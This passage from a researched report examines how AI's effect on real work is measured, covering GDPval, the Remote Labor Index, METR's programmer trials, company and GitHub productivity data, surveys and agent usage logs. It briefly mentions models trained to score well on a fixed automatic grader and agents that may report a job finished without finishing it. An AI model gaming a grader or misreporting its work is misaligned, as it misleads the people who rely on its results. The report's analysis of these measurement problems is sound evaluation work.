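where M is the model's working time, R the time to review its work, w its win rate and H the time the professional would need alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, so by itself it was 90 times as fast as the professional. But with w at 39%, T comes to about 360 minutes, and the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as before. Trying GPT-4o first would have made the professional slower.

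Review time limits the speed-up even for an excellent model. If w were 100% and nothing else changed, T would be about 114 minutes, a speed-up of 3.6 times. The formula may understate the speed-up, because companies also review work by people, and a professional who fixes a flawed draft may not need to start again. But it also leaves out the harm done when a reviewer misses a disastrous mistake.

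### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the test in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from freelance work. They hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, a site where clients post jobs, and bought samples of their past work for $41 on average. They added projects from elsewhere, including a few they commissioned. After removing unsuitable projects, they had 240, covering fields such as game development, product design, architecture, video and data analysis. They keep 230 private so that developers can't train on them.

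Each project has a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

Three graders compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's. The agent's work passes if most of them decide that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

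Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but a deliverable could satisfy its checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Design work was especially hard to capture in a checklist. They therefore had graders judge each deliverable as a whole and explain their decisions in writing.

When the index came out in October 2025, an agent called Manus had the highest score, 2.5%, or about six projects. Graders judged 46% of the agents' deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete. About 18% had corrupted files, and 15% were inconsistent, for example showing a house that looked different from one drawing to the next. A deliverable could have several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive charts.

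In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, about 16 times the best score thirteen months earlier. It reported scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With roughly 230 projects, the standard error of the top score is about 3 points, so luck in the choice of projects is very unlikely to explain the 20-point lead.

An all-or-nothing standard may make progress look more sudden than it is. An agent that used to finish a third of a project and now finishes nine tenths still scores zero, and a small further improvement can then make many projects acceptable. Because of this problem, Mazeika and colleagues added a second measure. Graders compare the work of two agents and choose the one closer to acceptable, and the Elo rating formula, borrowed from chess, converts these choices into scores on a scale where the freelancers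 score 1,000. In October 2025 the agents scored from 411 to 509, and newer models generally scored higher, even though almost none of the agents' work was acceptable.

The automation rate also counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equally. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). If agents still do better on cheap projects than on expensive ones, an automation rate of 41.3% corresponds to less than 41.3% of the money.

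### Why the same model scores 39% and 1.7%

In the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons on GDPval, close to parity with professionals, but completed only 1.7% of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Mostly freelancers on Upwork |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Standard for success | As good as a professional's work, or better | Acceptable to a reasonable client, and as good as the freelancer's work |
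| Average grading time | 109 minutes | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5's score | 39% | 1.7% |

A stricter standard for freelance work doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts review a selection of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated only about 29% of the losing deliverables bad or catastrophic, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, this suggests that fewer than a fifth of all its deliverables were unusable. GPT-5 might have scored above 80% on GDPval if graders had judged only whether the work was usable, which would make the gap wider.

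Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the work itself. The freelance projects are longer, and within GDPval too, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The freelance projects also depend far more on sight and sound. To finish an animation or a building plan, an agent has to look at its own work, notice what is wrong and fix it, which the agents of 2025 did badly. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration, in which models were already strong.

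The selection of projects also widens the gap between the scores. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming (the parts of a website or app that users don't see). Agents are unusually good at programming, so including more of it would probably have raised the index's scores from the start. GDPval leaves out work that needs tacit knowledge, specialised company software or conversations with other people, which probably raises its scores.

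Both tests are useful for tracking progress on the kind of work they contain, but their scores don't estimate how much work AI can do. A 40% score on the Remote Labor Index doesn't mean that agents could take over 40% of freelance jobs, let alone 40% of all jobs. A forecaster who used only one of the tests in 2025 would have started from a score near either human parity or zero, depending on the test.

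### Code that passes its tests but not a review

Programming allows a direct comparison of automated and human grading, because a program and a person can score the same code. In August 2025, METR published a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. When METR reviewed the passing code by hand, none of it was good enough to add to the projects without changes. Typical problems were too few new tests, missing documentation, untidy formatting and code that would be hard to maintain.

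METR estimated that a programmer could bring the code that passed the automatic tests up to standard in 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time needed to do the task without AI. An automatic score would count this code as a full success and a strict reviewer would count it as a failure, but neither result shows how much time the code saves.

In 2026, METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review solutions that pass the benchmark's tests, and found that they would reject about half. Maintainers want code to work, but they also want it to fit the rest of the project, solve the whole problem without breaking anything the tests don't cover, and be readable for whoever changes it next.

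Cutting the latest SWE-bench Verified scores in half would be a mistake. The solutions in METR's study came from agents of 2024 and 2025, and later agents may write code that maintainers like better. The agents also had only one try, while human contributors normally get comments and revise their code. Maintainers also reject code written by people, so the agents' rejection rate should be compared with the rate for human fixes.

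Forecasters need to know whether the share of passing solutions that maintainers reject is stable, just as they do for the penalty for messy tasks. The share could rise if companies train models to pass tests and neglect everything else, or fall if models learn to write cleaner code as they improve. METR's two studies show that maintainers reject some solutions that pass the tests, but the studies used different tasks and reviewers, so their results can't be combined into a trend.

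OpenAI has reported a similar gap for its own models. According to Newsroom America, they do worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret this result. METR's tasks are easier to do as well as easier to verify, so difficulty may explain some of the gap.

### Designing evaluations and rating philosophy

Tests can partly settle whether code is good, but the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR also includes work that has to be graded almost entirely by judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The graders knew this work well because it is part of METR's own job, and it is the sort of task that AI would need to do to automate AI research. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments.

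METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The same summary says that METR graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, for example if a design can be competent but add nothing that METR wants to know. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, so passing it is evidence of progress but doesn't show that METR could hand this work to a model.

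Grades in words also make it difficult to measure how fast agents are improving. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from "clearly below" and "borderline above", because the distance between them has no unit. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

On the philosophical arguments, the models performed worse than humans. METR had used a similar test two months earlier. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026) lists five tasks, including a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings and a limited-budget version of a well-known contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training time determines the result of the contest, but philosophy has no equivalent measure, so the natural one to use is agreement with human experts. A model can then lose points for missing a flaw in an argument or for seeing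 one that the experts missed.

That evaluation was preliminary. METR had access to the model for ten business days under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### Disagreement, cost and the missing client

Experts often disagree about which of two deliverables is better. On GDPval, two graders agreed 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, they decided that its work had been better in 23% of the ratings. A model that was always a little better than the professionals would therefore still lose a fair number of comparisons, and scores well below 100% may be close to the practical maximum. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that once scores get that high, the professional's work could be replaced with that of increasingly strong models. The comparison would still be useful for ranking models, but the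 score would no longer compare them with people.

Graders agreed far more often on the Remote Labor Index, giving the same pass-or-fail verdict 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy because nearly every project failed in October 2025. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of projects without looking at them would agree 94.2% of the time. The 94.4% figure is therefore little evidence of whether graders agree on borderline work. Their comparisons of two agents are more informative. Given three possible answers, graders chose the same one 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and they chose opposite agents only 5.9% of the time.

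The best agent now passes about two projects in five, so graders will see many more borderline cases. Mazeika and colleagues predicted that graders would agree less often as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. A grader can notice in eleven minutes that a video is eight seconds long, but may need longer to find a structural error in a good-looking set of building plans. Graders who miss such errors will overrate the agent.

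Careful grading is expensive. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task, which costs $86 at normal wages for their occupations. At that rate, 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000 for each model. The actual cost is probably lower, because experts can rank several deliverables at once and work faster when they already know the task. Paying people to do the tasks for comparison adds to the cost. Lee calculates that METR would have to pay at least $8,000 for one person's attempt at a 160-hour programming task, and it might not find anyone willing to do it.

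OpenAI trained a model to grade the work in place of human experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The model is a decent substitute for quick comparisons, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders and don't publish automatic grades for every task. Developers can also train models to score well with a fixed automatic grader, and its agreement with people could fall if they do.

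High costs keep the samples small. GDPval's published set has 220 tasks, so sampling error gives an overall score a standard error of up to 3.4 percentage points, which is small enough for an overall comparison. Each occupation has only five tasks, and the standard error for a single occupation can be as high as 22 points. Showing that AI has overtaken accountants but not lawyers would require many more tasks. The Remote Labor Index is also too small for such comparisons, with about ten projects for each of its 23 categories.

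Most importantly, both tests give the agent a complete brief, written by someone who had already done the job and knew what information it required. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. A freelancer can ask the client a question or show a first draft, but the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that depend on such exchanges.

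Patwardhan and colleagues tried to measure how much the detail in a request matters by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out hints such as where in the files to find certain data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks and tested only GPT-5, so it is unknown how much worse today's agents would do with the shorter requests. GPT-5 also had to guess what was missing, whereas an employee can ask the person who wrote the request.

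## Trials, company data and surveys of people working with AI

Uplift is the change in people's speed or output that AI causes. Expert grades of an agent's work don't measure uplift, because people also spend time writing prompts, waiting for the output, checking it and fixing it, and they may hand over tasks they could do faster alone. Measuring uplift requires knowing how the same work would have gone without AI, and benchmark scores don't provide that information.

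A randomised trial provides that comparison. Researchers let chance decide which people or tasks get AI and which don't. With enough of them, the two groups will be similar in skill, difficulty and everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from access to AI. For working time, the effect is

S = T(AI allowed) / T(AI forbidden) − 1

where T is the average time to finish a task. An S of −50% means that AI halves the time, and an S of +100% means that it doubles it.

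### Sixteen programmers who thought they were faster

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for five years on average.

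Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

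The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers had predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers' predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time tasks took. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why the time seemed shorter.

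Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the programmers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. They call this part of the analysis speculative because the sample is small. They also think AI could have helped considerably with small new projects or unfamiliar code.

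The experts had some reason to be optimistic, since two earlier trials had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. But the 56% speed-up was on a task in which programmers wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. The models' training data probably included many similar programs.

The tools in METR's trial are several generations old, so the 19% slowdown is not an estimate for current agents. Participants' misjudgment of their own speed may last longer, because it depends on how people perceive their work as well as on the model. Still, the evidence for it comes from 16 people in an unusual setting.

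### When programmers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's working time.

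METR doesn't trust even these estimates. By then, a growing number of programmers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for a quarter of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 12.5%, but if the programmer holds back the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures no saving. Dropping tasks after the coin flip distorts the result in a similar way, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

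METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Their reluctance therefore doesn't reliably show how much AI helps them. The programmers in the first trial were also enthusiastic about AI, but it slowed them down.

Agents also make working time harder to measure. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Others said that the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, differed with and without AI, so tasks that took the same time did not always produce comparable work.

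METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning AI by person instead of by task. If each person either always or never used AI, nobody could hold back particular tasks to avoid doing them by hand. However, even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

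### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that allows a more direct comparison with benchmarks. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use language models.

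At first, these 77 participants could choose among Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4 family, o3 and o4-mini. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues chose them for their strong results on biology benchmarks, on some of which leading models score higher than experts. The participants asked the models for advice and did the laboratory work themselves, so the trial did not test agents working alone.

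The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a large drop in the success rate, no change, or more than a doubling.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Results on partial progress suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher completion rates on 21 of 22 monitored steps. In that group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short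 of statistical significance. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Strong benchmark results did not lead to a clearer benefit, partly because experts write the benchmark questions in precise terms, while a novice has to work out what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI ordered materials sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because hand techniques are easier to learn by watching.

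Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. METR's programmers, by contrast, had remained optimistic about AI after using it. Failed experiments may have given the novices clearer feedback than the programmers got from finishing a task a little late.

### A company that set out to double its output

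Trials are usually small and short. Company records can cover hundreds of people for years, but those people or their managers decide who uses AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double output within twelve months. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the project.

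The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This increase includes everything else that changed at the company, so He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to estimate AI's share. It compares each developer's change in output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. If adopters increased their output by 30% and the others by 10%, the estimated effect would be 1.30/1.10, or an 18% increase. Their preferred model is

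log(y) = a + m + β₁ × A + β₂ × log(1 + L)

where y is a developer's number of pull requests in a month, a is a constant for that developer and m a constant for that month. A is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, and L is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the month before. At the usage levels of April 2026, starting to use AI multiplies output by about 1.12 and accumulated use multiplies it by another 1.31, for a total of 1.46.

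He and colleagues treat 1.46 as their main estimate, but most of it is based on accumulated use, which is weaker evidence of cause and effect. A developer who gets more done, or whose work suits AI, will also accumulate more AI-written lines. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet, give average increases of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. All the methods assume that without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Output was flat before adoption, which supports this assumption, but developers who changed other working habits in the same month they adopted AI would still distort the result.

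The evidence suggests that developers didn't raise the number by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, even though the company had announced that it wanted to double it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, although AI's wordy code could account for some of that growth. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The output figures don't show how much the review process changed. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose to 84%. Developers didn't undo changes more often, but that is a crude measure of quality because it misses code that works today but is hard to maintain later.

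The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones it was 12%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects. The evidence on experience is less consistent. He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. But Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that in a study of about 160,000 programmers, with data up to 2024, the gains went to experienced ones.

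He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending. Its monthly spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

### Much more code, slightly more software

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and measured their output at several stages of production. The table gives the increase from each of three kinds of tool, relative to developers' output before adopting it, and the combined effect of all three. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

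| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none possible | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by about 180% and releases by about 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work that AI speeds up less, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Part of the difference could also be unreal, because an agent that writes wordier code inflates the line count at the top of the table without adding anything useful.

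To estimate the effects, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison because many might have been using AI privately. However, other changes between the two years can look like an effect of AI. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a widely used programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Busy periods could therefore explain some, but not most, of the effect of agents on commits.

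The 180% is also an average of individual percentages, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Interactive agents increased commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The estimate for releases is less certain because it covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI. The estimate also varies by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for OpenAI's Codex.

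Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people use the additional software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, and has changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't increase on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

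These market figures have no comparison group, so an older trend could explain the growth in apps. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) gives an example of such a trend in software packages, the ready-made components that programmers reuse. Packages created after ChatGPT's release had 13 updates in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

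Company data and GitHub data also suggest different reasons why the benefit grows over time. In the company data, He and colleagues found that developers' output rose as they used AI more, which could mean that people learned to use it well or that the models improved. They couldn't separate the two explanations, because a made-up release date in a month without a new model appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues followed the earliest adopters of Claude Code on GitHub and found that the effect on commits levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that better models matter more than practice. The reason matters for forecasts because gains from practice would continue for a while even if models stopped improving.

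### What people say they save

Surveys are the cheapest way to ask about uplift, and they can cover work that leaves no record. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined usage data with a survey of scientists. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the survey had 637 respondents in the US and UK. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

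Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to Gamble. A count of papers or prompts would miss this. The scientists also reported a strong need to check AI's output. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory, where many hypotheses have to wait. Scientists can see their backlog, so they can probably judge its size better than the hours they would have needed without AI, which they have to imagine.

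The estimate of seven hours saved is therefore the least reliable part of the survey. METR's programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they had just done similar tasks with and without it. Their error can't be used to adjust the scientists' estimate, because the scientists do different work with newer tools. The true saving could be more or less than seven hours. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI models, led the survey.

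People may also forget to subtract the time they spend prompting AI and checking its work. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 office workers in the US, the UK and Australia by an institute sponsored by the AI company Glean. The workers said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they also spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already account for this, the net saving is under five hours. Three quarters of the workers said they had become more productive, but only 13% of organisations reported significant business gains. The workers may have overestimated their gains, or the time they save may not yet lead to more sales or lower costs.

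## Records of agents in everyday use

Companies that run agents keep logs of what users asked for, what the agent did and how long it took, so they don't have to rely on surveys. Logs cover far more people than a trial can, and every task in them is one that somebody wanted done. But users choose the tasks, and most have no answer key.

### From a session log to a success rate

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the programming interface that other companies use to build agents. Because there are too many transcripts for a team to read, and they contain customers' private work, companies have a language model read each one and answer fixed questions about what kind of task it was, how long a skilled person would have needed, and whether the agent succeeded. Researchers then count the answers.

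Protecting privacy in this way makes errors hard to find, because an outside researcher can't reread a doubtful session to see whether the agent finished the job or only reported that it had. Samples can also include few sessions per person. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, although users spend about 20 hours a week with the tool.

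The estimates of human time are especially uncertain. METR timed people on most of its tasks, but a model's estimate from a log is a guess. The research group Epoch AI used language models to guess how long the code of 41 core contributors to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex would have taken to write without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, an estimated 8% of the contributors' days contained work that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these time estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

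Summaries of usage records can mislead even when the labels are accurate. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that more than 70% of Codex users in May 2026 asked for at least one task that would take a person over an hour. Such tasks could still be a small share of all requests. If only 2% of requests were that long, someone who made 60 requests in a month would have a 70% chance of making at least one long request. The figure also counts requests whether or not Codex completed the task.

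### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

The most detailed records of agents' success come from OpenAI's research staff. *Research acceleration* (2026), a post published on 6 September, covers January to July. An "agentic classifier", a program that can investigate a session in several steps, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The success chart leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

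Success rates generally rose over those months at several task lengths, but researchers often had to help. In the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention.

Excluding unclear cases could change the success rate a good deal. If the classifier labels 40 of 100 tasks as successes, 20 as failures and 40 as unclear, the published rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. A rate based on 50 sessions also has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, or more if some sessions come from the same person.

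OpenAI's 18 November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The success rate therefore depends heavily on whether it includes successes that involved help. If more than half of the successes in the longer band still involved help in October, counting them would raise the rate from 35% to over 70%. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures are compatible with that claim only because the claim allows for human direction.

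Success also depends on the kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's summary with two others from the same post that the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports.

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
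| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The warning has some support, because OpenAI reported in its September post that the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of task at the top of the table, grew notably between January and August.

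A shift like this can raise the overall success rate a lot even if the agents don't improve. If a team used agents only for monitoring and for serving code, with the success rates above, and monitoring grew from 20% of its tasks to 60%, its overall rate would rise from 36% to 57%. OpenAI measured the growth in tokens, not tasks, and didn't break it down by task length, so the size of the effect on its published rates is unknown. Changes in the mix of tasks could also have lowered those rates, because OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which are harder. In that case, the published rates understate how much the agents improved.

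Heavy users may also skew the success rate. In October, the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. If heavy users run more sessions, a success rate over all sessions mostly reflects the results of people who have organised their work around agents.

### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Google released Gemini 4 Argon with a safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and a chart similar to OpenAI's that covers a single period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses both companies' data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, which is about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail.

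Naam compares these lengths with those expected from benchmarks. Among the models METR tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains. Extending this relationship to newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, respectively. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work, and that the gap is growing.

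Some of the gap comes from extending the relationship beyond the models METR measured. METR's 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. These figures are for models from two companies at different dates, but they suggest that the gap would be smaller with measured horizons instead of projected ones.

Another part of the difference may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR's contractors are new to each project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten leaves factors of about 3 and 4, or about two doublings, which would take seven to nine months at METR's doubling time of 131 days. But ten is the top of the range, and the correction is right only if the times in the company data are experts' times. OpenAI describes them only as the estimated time a human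 would take. If its classifier estimated the time for a competent newcomer, no correction is needed.

The definitions of success differ too. A METR run succeeds if the result passes the scorer. By the November definition, an OpenAI task fails if the researcher had to step in, which can happen because the agent went wrong or because the researcher thought of something better halfway through. Researchers may also want more than working code, as the maintainers of open-source projects do. These differences lower the company figures relative to the benchmark.

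Naam's adjustment deals with vague and impossible requests, at least for OpenAI. Requests that nobody could have fulfilled should be left out when measuring what a model can do, but a forecast of how often an agent will finish its work next month should include them, because researchers will keep making them.

The 80% threshold makes the comparison fragile. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, also fails one request in ten for reasons unrelated to length, such as a broken tool. To reach 80% overall, it has to succeed on 89% of the other requests, which it does only on tasks shorter than about an hour and a half. If one request in five fails this way, the agent doesn't reach 80% at any length.

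Errors in the estimated human times have a similar effect. They put some hard tasks in the short bands and some easy tasks in the long ones, so success appears to depend less on task length than it really does, and the 80% point moves towards shorter tasks. The figures of 9 and 16 minutes also lie between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get more difficult as they get longer. If the same is true of research tasks, a change of a few percentage points in the success rate could move the 80% point almost anywhere in that range.

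The published figures from November allow a rough check. Each band can stand for a single length at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter one and 5.7 for the longer. METR's curve through the two success rates for each month then gives these lengths:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

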